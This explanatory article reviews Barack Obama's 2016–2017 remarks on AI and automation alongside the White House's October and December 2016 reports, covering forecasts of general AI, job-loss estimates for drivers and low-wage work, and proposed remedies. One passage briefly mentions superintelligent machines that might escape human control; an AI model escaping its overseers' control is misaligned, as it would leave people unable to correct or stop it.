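# Barack Obama on AI and automation at the 2016 Frontiers Conference and in his farewell address

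## The White House's AI work in 2016 and its October report

On 13 October 2016, President Barack Obama spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) at the White House Frontiers Conference, a meeting on science and technology in Pittsburgh. In his farewell address on 10 January 2017, he told the country that the next economic dislocations would come from automation, not from overseas. He discussed the subject briefly both times. Each speech came soon after a government report on the same subject. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), here called the October report, appeared the day before the conference. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), here called the December report, appeared three weeks before the farewell address. Nearly all the definitions, forecasts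 and job estimates are in the reports, which Obama's officials wrote.

### The sequence of events

The work began on 3 May 2016, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) announced a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence and a series of public workshops. Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* listed four workshops, on law in Seattle, social good in Washington, safety in Pittsburgh, and the near-term economy in New York. OSTP later added a fifth at an entrepreneurship summit in Palo Alto. By the end of the series on 7 July, more than 2,000 people had attended in person.

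In June OSTP also asked the public for written comments. It received 161, from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies. Felten and Lyons (2016) released the comments on 6 September in *Public Input and Next Steps*, where they also announced an AI event at the upcoming Frontiers Conference.

The White House released its first AI report on 12 October 2016. Writing for the computer scientists who had co-hosted the Washington workshop, Wright and Hager counted 23 recommendations in it (*White House OSTP Report*, 2016). A companion document, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), set seven priorities for federal research, including long-term investment, the safety of AI systems and shared public datasets. Obama discussed AI in Pittsburgh on 13 October and in an interview with WIRED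 that autumn. The December report came out on the 20th, before his farewell address.

The subcommittee drafted the October report, which Obama neither wrote nor signed. It had seats for twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Labor and the CIA. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology co-chaired the subcommittee, and Terah Lyons, a policy adviser in OSTP, was its executive secretary. John Holdren, OSTP's director, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, signed the covering letter.

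### Automation, narrow AI and general AI

The council used "automation" to mean a machine doing work that a person might otherwise have done. The work can be physical or mental, and AI is only one way to automate it. The council distinguished automation from cases where a machine adds to what a worker can do. Its example of such a case was a study of cancer diagnosis from images of lymph node cells. The AI system had an error rate of 7.5 percent and a human pathologist 3.5 percent, but combining the two reduced the rate to 0.5 percent.

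The council used the term "narrow AI" for systems built for one kind of task, such as playing a strategic game, translating, driving a car or recognising images. These systems had improved quickly by 2016. On a popular image-recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of about 5 percent. "General AI" meant a future system at least as capable as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". The council saw "a broad chasm" between the two. Each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, and decades of attempts to reach general AI by broadening narrow systems had made little progress.

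Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, explained that the public tends to miss this distinction because every intelligent creature people had met before AI was a generalist. People naturally assume that a machine that is world-class at the board game Go could at least cope with driving a car. Bundy (2017), in his *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, called narrow systems "idiot savants" and complained that the council had recommended nothing to help the public understand the difference.

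### What the council recommended

The council advised starting from existing law when regulating AI. If a product containing AI falls under an existing safety regime, officials should first ask whether the current rules cover the risk, and only then whether to adapt them. If new rules would raise costs or slow a useful product, officials should look for a cheaper way to achieve the same safety. Commenters broadly agreed that general regulation of AI research or practice would be unwise at that time.

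Drone regulation is an example of this method. In August 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration, which already governed the airspace, began to allow widespread commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds, in daylight, no higher than 400 feet and within the operator's sight. It planned to relax those limits as safety data came in. The method works well when AI is part of a product that an agency already oversees, but it offers less guidance for general-purpose systems that don't fall under any particular agency.

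The council also wanted more public money for research. The federal government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015, with a preliminary estimate of $1.2 billion for 2016. The council made the standard economic argument that firms do too little basic research because the firm that pays for it bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. It cited work putting research spending at between a quarter and a half of the level that would be best for growth. It set no target for AI and asked only for a steady increase, with an emphasis on basic and long-term work. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, had told the New York workshop in July that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it.

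The October report covers jobs only briefly. The council expected AI to automate tasks that nobody could automate before and to harm lower-wage jobs most. It left further analysis to a study of AI, automation and the US job market, which Recommendation 15 called for by the end of the year and which became the December report. Bundy thought the October report left out the hard part. He argued that society readjusts slowly while AI might move fast, and that AI would probably destroy more jobs than it created, at least at first. He also pointed to writers who expected AI to harm professional work as well as low-skilled work.

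The council's most debatable position concerned superintelligence, the idea of machines that far exceed people in ability and might escape their control. It judged that fears of such machines "should have little impact on current policy", a position Bundy called wise. The council reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should work on the security, privacy and safety failures of existing systems, because those failures matter anyway and the work builds the capacity to handle worse ones. It should also fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

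The argument is sound if superintelligence is far away, because only then do the two policies coincide. A government that expected it within a few years would have reason to do things that otherwise make little sense, such as restricting the training of the most capable systems.

### The 20-year forecast

In the covering letter of 12 October, Holdren and Smith wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed people in broadly applicable intelligence within 20 years. The body of the report gives a looser estimate, that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". The council described this as the consensus of private-sector experts and agreed with it.

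The letter that opens the December report, published ten weeks later, repeats the sentence from the October letter nearly word for word but changes "very unlikely" to "unlikely". Holdren and Smith signed both letters, and Furman and two other senior officials also signed the second. They gave no reason for the change, which may be only stylistic, but taken literally the new wording is meaningfully less confident.

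The council had good reason to be cautious, because AI has a long history of failed predictions. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Early forecasts about machine translation were even less accurate. The council cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI within the next 20 years, regardless of when they were made. The companion research plan took a similar view of the technology itself. It said that virtually all progress had been in narrow AI, but that a "third wave" of more general systems might be starting.

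But the same record also casts doubt on the council's own forecast. Another review it cited found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. If so, the council's confident judgment that general AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years deserves no special trust either. Experts also disagreed more than the word "consensus" suggests. The council reported that their predictions ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and it described a survey in which half of the AI researchers who answered thought general AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Someone who gives even odds for 2040 can hardly call 2036 very unlikely. The council fairly described the survey's predictions as highly uncertain, but it stated its own with less hesitation.

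### Three milestones, ten years on

Because predicted dates were so unreliable, the council's staff also asked researchers at the workshops how a government could tell that general AI might be getting close. The answers fell into three groups. Some researchers expected narrow systems to broaden gradually until one could handle a wide range of loosely structured tasks. One example was a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning. Others looked for a single method that would do what had previously taken several. A third group pointed to particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn Chinese-to-French translation much faster, or learn to write poetry in Russian.

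Robots cannot yet clean houses reliably. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 system on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to it. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour.

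Results on a single chore are similar. *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) compared several control programs on a two-armed robot. The best one removed all the dirt in 60 percent of its 20 attempts. The figure rose to 70 percent if faint spots were allowed, and to 90 percent if a person could step in once to free a stuck robot. Another program usually ran to the end without trouble but failed to clean the toilet. Planning is a weakness even in simulation. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,350 trials of household tasks in simulated homes, and the best of their three planners completed 45.3 percent.

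Companies are pressing ahead anyway. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco firm that is betting on humanoids for a home-cleaning service.

The milestone of applying a single method across a larger domain has been passed. In 2016 the council thought it infeasible to extend one narrow solution into a general one. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) shows that by October 2026 the same general-purpose models, among them OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable, could be applied to household tasks, simulated science experiments, a humanoid body and robot arms. Ten years earlier each of those would have been a separate research programme with its own techniques. The models were far from reliable, but the milestone did not require mastery. Astra succeeded in 76 of 182 assignments with robot arms and Fable in 45. In a test of sitting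 down, Astra five times brought the humanoid within 20 centimetres of its target and gave the command to sit, but the humanoid never ended up properly seated. Specialist robotics is also moving towards more general methods. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes one control program for 100 simulated activities, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal.

Transfer learning has been achieved in language, though not quite as the researchers described. Today's large language models can translate between Chinese and French and write verse in Russian without a separate system for each task. They were trained on all three languages rather than working them out from English and Spanish. But they can take on new tasks from a short instruction, which is the practical result the researchers hoped for.

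Robots can still fail to transfer what they have learned, even in very simple cases. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports that a robot running a control program called π0.5 put an eggplant on a plate in four out of five tries. When the task was to pick out the ingredient for ratatouille, which was the same eggplant, it failed all five times. The team's own system, Pigey, succeeded every time, so this failure can be overcome.

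The lack of a housecleaning robot is weak evidence that general AI is far off, because housecleaning is a harder test than the council's definition requires. The council defined general AI by cognitive tasks, and cleaning a house also takes hands, touch and a body that does not get stuck. The toilet-cleaning team attributed the faint leftover spots mainly to hardware. A machine could in principle meet the council's definition and still be poor at making beds.

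The forecast has ten years left to run, so nobody can yet say whether it was right. In 2016 it rested mainly on the wide gap between narrow and general AI, and on the long failure to close that gap by broadening existing systems. Developers have since broadened AI systems a great deal. "Very unlikely" is now too strong for 2036, and December's "unlikely" would need a better argument than the officials had at the time.

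## What Obama said in Pittsburgh

Obama repeated none of his officials' forecasts about general AI when he spoke in Pittsburgh the day after the October report came out. His prepared speech was about science as a whole. He made his one substantial remark about automation afterwards, in a panel discussion on medicine. He discussed AI at length only once that week, in a magazine interview.

### The conference

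The White House held the one-day Frontiers Conference with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh. Carnegie Mellon University put the audience for Obama's speech at 700 leaders from academia, industry and government. The event grew out of the November issue of the technology magazine WIRED, which Obama guest-edited on the theme of frontiers. A White House (2016) notice of 7 October listed five frontiers: personal (health), local (cities), national (AI), global (climate) and interplanetary (space). The "national" frontier also covered data science, robotics and automation. The University of Pittsburgh's August announcement, *President Obama to Host White House Frontiers Conference in Pittsburgh*, named job creation and skills among the themes that would run through all five.

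The AI session ran from 8:30 to noon at Carnegie Mellon, at the same time as the other four sessions. According to the programme printed in The Pitt News, it opened with short talks called "AI for Good", on subjects including wildlife preservation, Pittsburgh's traffic jams and health care. A panel on good practice in industry included people from Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Uber. The last panel, "Challenges of AI", included Denis McDonough, Obama's chief of staff, along with computer scientists, law professors and Andrew McAfee of MIT, who studied how digital technology changes business and work. This panel was the most likely place for any planned discussion of automation and jobs that day.

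Obama spoke as part of the conference's health frontier. He began at 3:21 p.m., more than three hours after the AI session was scheduled to end.

### The speech

Obama mentioned artificial intelligence by name twice in his *Remarks at the White House Frontiers Conference at Carnegie Mellon University* (2016). Early on, he called Pittsburgh the birthplace of some of "the most advanced artificial intelligence and robotics systems" in the world. Near the end, he credited his audience with using AI, along with big data, robotics and automation, "for the good of all of us". He did not mention the report that his officials had published the day before.

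Obama spent most of the speech defending science and public funding for it. He criticised politicians who called climate change a hoax, and one who had taken a snowball onto the Senate floor to disprove global warming. He argued that the harm they did went beyond bad climate policy, because they were also trying to "gut" the research budgets that had led to GPS, MRI scanners and Siri, Apple's voice assistant. He held up the American response to Sputnik as a model. When the Soviet Union reached space first, he said, Americans did not deny that the satellite was there, but built a space programme and got to the Moon. He added that the country would waste talent if it left out girls, poor children and immigrants, and pointed out that all six of that year's American Nobel laureates in science were immigrants.

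When Obama spoke about work, he presented technology only as a source of new jobs. His example was Pittsburgh, which he said had recovered "after an iconic industry fell on tougher times" by investing in science and technology. He did not say whether imports or machines had hurt the steel industry. Three months later, in his farewell address, he said the next wave of economic disruption would come from automation rather than from overseas.

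Some evidence supports his account of the city. VOA's *'Innovation is in Our DNA,' Obama Announces Research, Innovation Funding* (2016) cites the head of Carnegie Robotics, a local firm, who said the number of robotics companies in Pittsburgh had doubled in four years to 40 and the number of robotics employees had tripled. But growth in robotics does not show that former steelworkers got the new jobs, and Obama did not claim that they had.

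Obama closed by talking about Nathan Copeland, whom he had met half an hour earlier. A car accident in 2004 had left Copeland unable to move his arms or legs. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh had implanted four arrays of tiny electrodes in his brain, each about half the size of a button, and connected them to a robotic arm. Copeland could now move the arm by thinking about it. According to Obama, Copeland was the first person to feel with prosthetic fingers. He could sense pressure precisely but not heat or cold, and he felt nothing in the thumb. The two men shook hands and bumped fists.

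Copeland's arm is a good example of a machine that adds to what a person can do, which the October report distinguished from automation. According to the companion research plan, as summarized in *Thoughts from White House Frontier's Conference and the National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (Wright, Hager and Mynatt, 2016), most AI systems will work with people "rather than replace" them. The speech alone would have given an audience the same impression.

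Two days later Obama made the case again in his radio and video address, the White House's *Weekly Address* (2016). He repeated his references to the snowball, Sputnik, Siri and Copeland's arm, but did not mention AI or automation.

### Where the $300 million went

In the speech Obama announced "more than $300 million" in federal and private commitments. He named smart cities, precision medicine (treatment fitted to a patient's genes and circumstances), small satellites and brain research as the beneficiaries. GeekWire (2016) gave the amounts:

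| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Technology for cities, such as easing traffic congestion (public and private money) | $165 million |
| Brain research | $70 million |
| Small satellites | $50 million |
| Precision Medicine Initiative | $16 million |

These four amounts add up to $301 million, so almost none of the total could be for a separate AI programme. FedScoop's *White House eyes new frontiers with $300M in cross-sector tech investments*, which quotes the White House fact sheet, lists the same amounts, as does MeriTalk.

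VOA reported that some of the money would go into a White House report on the future of AI. This is almost certainly a mistake, since that report was already public. The error probably came from the way the White House presented its news. Benton's *Harnessing the Possibilities of Science, Technology, and Innovation*, a summary of the announcement, lists the AI report with the cities and the satellites but gives no sum for it. VOA also said that two criminal-justice data projects would get support, but the list mentions only their growth to more than 100 communities each. The American Geosciences Institute (2016) likewise included AI among the fields the money would cover, without giving an amount.

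Some of the money for cities may still have paid for AI. It included nearly $65 million in Department of Transportation grants. Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx mentioned automated vehicles and data analytics when he announced them. Pittsburgh's share was $11 million. That morning, a Carnegie Mellon researcher was scheduled to speak about using AI to relieve the city's traffic.

The funding announced in Pittsburgh included no new money specifically for AI, although the October report had called for a steady increase. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the government was already spending more than a billion dollars a year on AI research.

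### "Driverless Uber"

After the speech, Obama joined a panel led by Atul Gawande, a surgeon and writer for the *New Yorker*. The other panelists were Kafui Dzirasa, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at Duke University; Riccardo Sabatini, a physicist who applied machine learning to genetics; and Zoë Keating, a cellist whose husband had been diagnosed with advanced lung cancer. They talked mainly about medical research, patients' control of their own records and how to keep genetic data safe. Sabatini and Keating both brought up AI. Keating imagined a system that would go through a patient's data and point things out to the doctor, with a human still involved at the end. In the White House (2016) transcript of the discussion, Obama never uses the words "AI" or "automation".

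Obama's remark about driving came in reply to Gawande, who had asked why science seemed to be under fire. Dzirasa thought people stop arguing about science once it is useful to them, as they had with the polio vaccine. Keating wanted more people to take part in science. Obama gave an economic answer. "Any scientific revolution is, by definition, contesting the status quo," he said, and new knowledge would affect many "legacy systems" on which people's incomes depend.

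Obama's first example was self-driving cars. He said that a "huge percentage" of Americans made their living by driving, "oftentimes a pretty good living", and would understandably worry about what the cars meant for them. He recalled the fights between Uber, the ride-hailing company, and the owners of taxi medallions, the permits that many cities require for a cab, and said "it's actually driverless Uber that is going to be even more challenging".

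He did not explain why, but the reason is easy to infer. Uber took business from people who had paid for medallions, but it still needed drivers, and a driverless Uber would eliminate their jobs too. Pittsburgh was already testing a fleet of self-driving cars, as Obama had noted in his speech, and Carnegie Mellon had one of its own on display that had won a government-sponsored race in 2007. He did not say how many jobs were at stake or give a date, though the December report would try to estimate the number.

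Health care was his second example. The American system had grown up over 50 or 60 years, and people made money from every part of it. Some critics of the Affordable Care Act, his health insurance law, had fair objections, he said, but others opposed the law because it threatened their "pocketbooks".

GeekWire made this passage sound more like a forecast about AI than it was. It reported that Obama had acknowledged the challenges that more sophisticated AI, robotics and automation would pose for the workforce, then quoted the line about driverless Uber, followed directly by "The same is true in the health care field." This makes him seem to predict that machines will threaten doctors and nurses as well as drivers. In the White House transcript, the health care sentence introduces his point about the Affordable Care Act. The two fields were alike in that people who earn a living from the existing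 arrangements have a reason to resist change.

This explanation of resistance was more generous than the one in his speech, where he described opponents of science as people who ignored facts. A driver who fears self-driving cars may have the facts right. Yet Obama went straight on to talk about information. He wanted people to argue from agreed facts, to have reliable places to find them online, and to learn at school how to tell true claims from false ones. Those are reasonable answers to climate denial, but they don't help someone who is about to lose a job.

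### What government has to worry about

Obama came closer to an answer at the end of the panel, though he did not connect it to drivers. He said business leaders sometimes told him how to run things. Their advice would be terrific, he said, if all he had to do was make a widget or an app, without worrying "about whether poor people could afford the widget" or whether the app had unintended consequences. But part of government's job was "dealing with problems that nobody else wants to deal with". He gave the example of caring for veterans, which the country owes them but which appears on no company's balance sheet. He asked people in science and technology who were tempted to give up on government or "blow up the system" to get involved and accept imperfect results.

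The argument applies to automation. A company that replaces its drivers saves their wages, and someone else has to deal with what happens to the drivers. By Obama's reasoning that is a public problem, but he did not say so in Pittsburgh or propose a policy for it.

### The WIRED interview

Obama's longest discussion of AI that week appeared in WIRED on 12 October, the same day as the October report. He had chosen to talk with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, and the magazine's editor, Scott Dadich, moderated. According to MIT News, they covered cybersecurity, self-driving cars, the technology industry's lack of diversity, and the roles of government, companies and universities. They also discussed "extended intelligence", the use of machine learning to augment human abilities, which Copeland's arm illustrated the next day.

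The University of Pittsburgh quoted two hopeful phrases from the interview on its conference page. Obama had said that AI could "create a vastly more productive and efficient economy" and that such an economy could "generate enormous prosperity and opportunity". The page also promoted AI research at the two host universities, so the quotations can't be assumed to represent the balance of the whole interview.

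Nextgov's *Satellite, data projects on White House agenda* (2016) reports that Obama also worried advanced algorithms could game the stock market. This worry concerned narrow AI, since a program can exploit a market without anything like human intelligence. On a press call that day, Ed Felten said that simpler forms of AI were already trading automatically and that efforts to keep the markets stable were under way.

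### Compared with the October report

Obama and the National Science and Technology Council agreed most closely on research. The council had made an economic argument for public funding, while Obama gave examples such as GPS and the internet, which he credited to the Pentagon's research agency.

Obama wanted the Food and Drug Administration to rethink its rules for genetic treatments, which differ from mechanical devices such as artificial limbs. But he did not want to "blow up" the agency, because someone has to keep "snake oil" off the market. The council likewise preferred to adapt existing rules to AI.

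Obama said almost nothing specific to AI in the speech or the panel. He did not distinguish narrow from general AI, and he did not discuss superintelligence or how soon machines might match people. The speech also left out the jobs that AI might threaten, which is harder to explain because his officials had just made the subject a priority. Nextgov reported that on the 12 October press call, Felten had put AI's effect on jobs and the economy among the top policy questions of the coming years.

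The council expected AI to harm lower-wage work most, but when Obama got to threatened jobs on the panel, he talked about drivers, many of whom he thought were earning well. If he was right about their pay, automation could also reach people who had found a decent living without a degree, and they would lose more income than lower-wage workers.

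## The December jobs report and the farewell address

Staff from five White House offices, including the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), wrote the December report, and the CEA made the job estimates. The report covered the job losses that Obama had only touched on in Pittsburgh when he mentioned driverless Uber cars. With a month left in office, the officials described those losses as a challenge for "the next Administration and its successors".

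### Growth, and who gains from it

The officials welcomed AI because they thought the economy needed it. American output per hour of work had grown by 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995, but by only 1.0 percent a year in the decade after 2005, and the slowdown had held back wages. AI had not yet made much measurable difference, but in principle it could, since a machine that takes over part of a job lets a firm produce the same amount with fewer hours of labour. They gave farming as an example of where this can lead. Almost half of American workers were in agriculture in 1870 and fewer than 2 percent were by 2016, yet the country grew more food than it ate.

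The Executive Office of the President did not expect the gains to spread evenly on their own. Since the late 1970s, the share of national income going to the bottom 90 percent of households had fallen from two-thirds to about half. Inequality had risen less in other rich countries that used much the same technology over that period, so the officials inferred that policy and institutions make a large difference. They pointed to job training and help with job searches. The United States spent 0.1 percent of its national income on these, while the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spent an average of 0.6 percent. That comparison is only suggestive, because these countries differ from the United States in many other ways.

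### Skill-biased technical change

To forecast who would lose out, the officials relied on the idea of skill-biased technical change, which raises demand for skilled workers relative to less skilled ones. Computers had this effect in the late twentieth century. They were good at predictable tasks that a programmer could spell out, so they took over much of the work of filing clerks, switchboard operators and travel agents. They also made people who solved problems or worked with abstract ideas more productive. Employers therefore wanted more graduates, who already earned more, and the pay gap widened. The officials cited an estimate that this change in tasks explained about 60 percent of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

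Technology can also favour less skilled workers. In the nineteenth century, factories with interchangeable parts allowed them to replace artisans. One explanation is that artisans were scarce and expensive, so the most profitable machines were those that made them unnecessary. By that logic, the high pay of graduates in 2016 gave firms a reason to automate graduates' work. The officials noticed this and mentioned medical imaging software that lets less specialised staff make diagnoses, and tax software that lets less trained preparers replace accountants. But they still expected, largely because of two studies, that AI would hurt less skilled workers most over the following decade.

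### Forty-seven percent or nine

The two studies gave very different estimates of how many American jobs were at risk. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, put the figure at 47 percent. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations according to whether existing equipment could do all of the occupation's tasks, given enough data. They then described 702 occupations by nine measures of things that were difficult for machines, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a statistical model on the 70 labelled occupations and used it to estimate each of the 702 occupations' probability of automation from these measures. The 47 percent was the share of American workers in occupations with a probability above 0.7, which the study counted as high risk.

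After learning from the researchers' answers for half of the 70 occupations, the model predicted their answers for the other half with a score of nearly 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The answers were therefore consistent with one another, but they could still have been wrong about the technology.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines take over tasks rather than occupations, and that two people with the same job title may do quite different tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98 percent chance of automation, but only 24 percent of those clerks did their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact. Only 4 percent of retail salespeople, whose score was 92 percent, did so. Using a survey in which individual workers reported their tasks, Arntz and her colleagues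 estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's scores and gave each worker a new score. Only 9 percent of American workers scored 70 percent or higher.

The lower figure starts from the same scores, so it is not an independent estimate of what machines can do. The cut-off also explains part of the gap. The new method moved many jobs from the extremes towards the middle, and a job that fell from 90 percent to 65 percent dropped out of the count without becoming safe. Looking at tasks is the better way to judge whether a whole job could disappear, but people can lose their jobs even if none of those jobs can be fully automated. For example, if software does half the work of four bookkeepers, their employer may keep only two.

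Neither figure was a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, and their time frame was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Arntz and colleagues noted that firms adopt technology slowly, that workers can switch to other tasks, and that new technology also creates jobs.

The White House officials noted that shrinking and closing businesses eliminate about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses add slightly more. Spread evenly over 20 years, a loss of 47 percent comes to about 0.6 percent every three months, a tenth of that normal turnover. But a worker whose whole occupation disappears has to start again, while a cook whose restaurant closes can cook somewhere else. The officials cited evidence that people who lose long-held jobs in events such as plant closures still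 earn at least 10 percent less a decade later.

### Low pay and high risk

The CEA used Frey and Osborne's scores to compare low-paid and high-paid work. According to the December report, 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying more.

These numbers are median probabilities of automation, not shares of jobs. They first appeared ten months earlier in *Technology and Innovation* (2016), a chapter of the CEA's annual economic report. The economists sorted occupations by wage and took the median probability of automation in each band, which gave 0.83, 0.31 and 0.04. A score of 0.83 for the typical low-wage occupation does not mean that 83 percent of low-wage jobs were at high risk. The December chart has the same three numbers, and its axis is still labeled "Median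 Probability of Automation".

The Washington Examiner's *White House* (2016) had reported the February figure as an 83 percent chance that robots would take low-wage workers' jobs. That is closer to the original calculation, but it treats a judgment about what machines could do as a prediction of what employers would do.

The mistake does not affect the ranking, and estimates by education show the same pattern. Arntz and her colleagues estimated that 44 percent of American workers who had not finished high school were in highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree.

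### Counting the drivers

The officials' most detailed estimate was for self-driving vehicles. The CEA listed occupations that consist mainly of driving, estimated a range for the share of jobs in each that the technology threatened, and multiplied those shares by the number of jobs in the occupation.

| Occupation | Jobs in May 2015 | Share threatened | Jobs threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 0.8–1.0 | 1,342,620–1,678,280 |
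| Light-truck and delivery drivers | 826,510 | 0.2–0.6 | 165,300–495,910 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 505,560 | 0.3–0.4 | 151,670–202,220 |
| Self-employed drivers (ride-sharing) | 364,000 | 0.9–1.0 | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 0.6–1.0 | 108,580–180,960 |
| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 0.6–1.0 | 101,170–168,620 |
| Total | 3,723,930 | | about 2.2–3.1 million |

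The weights depend on what else the driver does. A school-bus driver also looks after children, which someone would still have to do on a self-driving bus. An intercity bus driver has fewer other duties. The CEA left out jobs that involve only a little driving because it expected those workers to benefit. A salesperson, for example, could work in the car on the way to a customer.

Heavy trucks account for more than half of the total at either end of the range, so the estimate depends mostly on the weight given to them. The CEA said it based its weights on job descriptions, case studies and surveys of existing and planned technology, but it gave no calculation for the individual weights. If the lower weight for heavy trucks were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the low estimate would fall by about 670,000 jobs.

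The total includes both jobs that the technology would eliminate and jobs it would substantially change, but it excludes any new jobs that cheaper transport might create. The CEA gave no date for these changes and warned that they could take "years or decades", because firms adopt technology some time after it becomes possible.

### The remedies, and the case against a basic income

The officials proposed three strategies: investing in AI, educating and training people for future jobs, and helping workers through the transition while making sure they share in the growth.

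The officials proposed a large expansion of job training. The main federal programme trained only about 175,000 people a year, and they calculated that raising its budget from $3 billion to $18 billion, which would match Germany's spending as a share of national income, would pay to train another 2.5 million. They also wanted two free years of community college and stronger unemployment insurance, which then reached fewer than one in three unemployed Americans.

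Obama had proposed a newer idea, wage insurance, in which the government would replace up to half of the lost wages when a displaced worker takes a job that pays less. Workers who lose a job they have held for more than 20 years earn nearly a quarter less on average when they start again. Under the proposal, a driver whose pay fell from $20 an hour to $15 could get back up to $2.50 an hour. The payment would also give people a reason to return to work quickly. Congress never enacted the proposal.

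The officials argued against replacing the existing safety net with a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. They reprinted part of Furman's July speech to the New York workshop. Furman thought the danger was that workers would lack the skills for the new jobs or fail to find them, not that automation would make most people unemployable. Training and help with job searches address those problems directly, while a basic income, in his view, meant "giving up on the possibility of workers' remaining employed".

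Furman's main objection to a basic income depends on the forecast that there will still be enough jobs to train people for. Elsewhere the officials conceded that AI might in theory greatly reduce the need for workers, and that society might then have to distribute income by some means other than wages, though they called this speculative. If it happened, the objection would no longer apply. The objection is also weaker against a basic income that the government pays on top of existing programmes, since training could continue alongside it.

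### The farewell address

Obama gave his farewell address in Chicago on 10 January 2017. Three days earlier, in *The President's Weekly Address* (2017), he had said it would be about citizenship. In the *Farewell Address* (2017), he used the word "automation" once and did not mention AI or robots.

The speech was about the state of American democracy, and Obama raised automation under the first threat he described. He argued that democracy "won't work without a sense that everyone has economic opportunity". The economy had recovered well and unemployment was near a ten-year low, but many families had been "left behind", among them the laid-off factory worker and the waitress who could barely pay her bills. He said such people come to believe that "the game is fixed against them" and that government serves only the powerful, which makes politics more cynical and divided.

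Donald Trump had won the presidency two months earlier after a campaign in which he blamed trade deals for the loss of factory jobs. Obama partly agreed, saying that trade should be "fair and not just free". He then said the next wave of economic dislocations "won't come from overseas" but from "the relentless pace of automation", which makes many "good, middle-class jobs obsolete".

Obama's claim was about the future, and he did not say how much of the damage already done came from imports and how much from machines. His claim could also include much more than AI, whereas the December report was specifically about automation driven by AI.

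Obama raised the subject for political as well as economic reasons. He warned that if the country did not create opportunity for everyone, the "disaffection and division" that had stalled progress would get worse. The officials had written mostly about wages, skills and growth, but Obama also worried about what people who lost their jobs would come to think of their government.

### The "new social compact"

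Obama's answer was a "new social compact" with four parts: education for all children, the power to unionise for better wages, an updated safety net, and a tax code under which those who gain most from the new economy meet their obligations. All four have counterparts in the December report, education in its second strategy and the rest in its third. On taxes, the officials worried that AI would shift income from workers to owners of capital, and they listed Obama's existing proposals to raise the top capital gains rate to 28 percent and to tax the gains on inherited assets.

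The passage leaves out investment in AI, the officials' first strategy. That is understandable in a speech about people who felt the economy had failed them, but it removes half of the officials' case, in which AI was also a remedy for slow growth. Obama did praise innovation later in the speech. He also recalled seeing scientists help a paralysed man regain his sense of touch. The man was almost certainly Nathan Copeland, whom Obama had met in Pittsburgh.

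Obama also narrowed the education proposal, promising education to "all our kids" but leaving out the retraining that the officials wanted for millions of adults. Better schools would do little for older workers who lost their jobs, such as a 50-year-old truck driver.

Obama did not mention the report, and the overlap does not prove that he took the passage from it. Several of the remedies were already his policies, and the officials had cited them as his.

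### Middle-class jobs

Obama spoke of the threat to middle-class jobs, while his officials found the risk concentrated among lower-paid and less educated workers. Frey and Osborne had written that computers mainly replaced middle-income jobs in recent decades, but they expected machines to replace mostly low-wage jobs in the near future. Obama's description fits the earlier pattern better.

The December report still gave Obama some support. The officials raised the possibility that automation would further "hollow out" middle-skill jobs and suggested that workers might then need extra wage protection. Their main example also supports him, since heavy-truck drivers, the largest group in the CEA's count, earned an average of $20.43 an hour, compared with $12.53 for taxi drivers. The CEA found that some truck and delivery drivers earned more than other people with the same education and might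 not regain that advantage if they lost their jobs. Obama had made much the same point in Pittsburgh when he said that many drivers made a good living.

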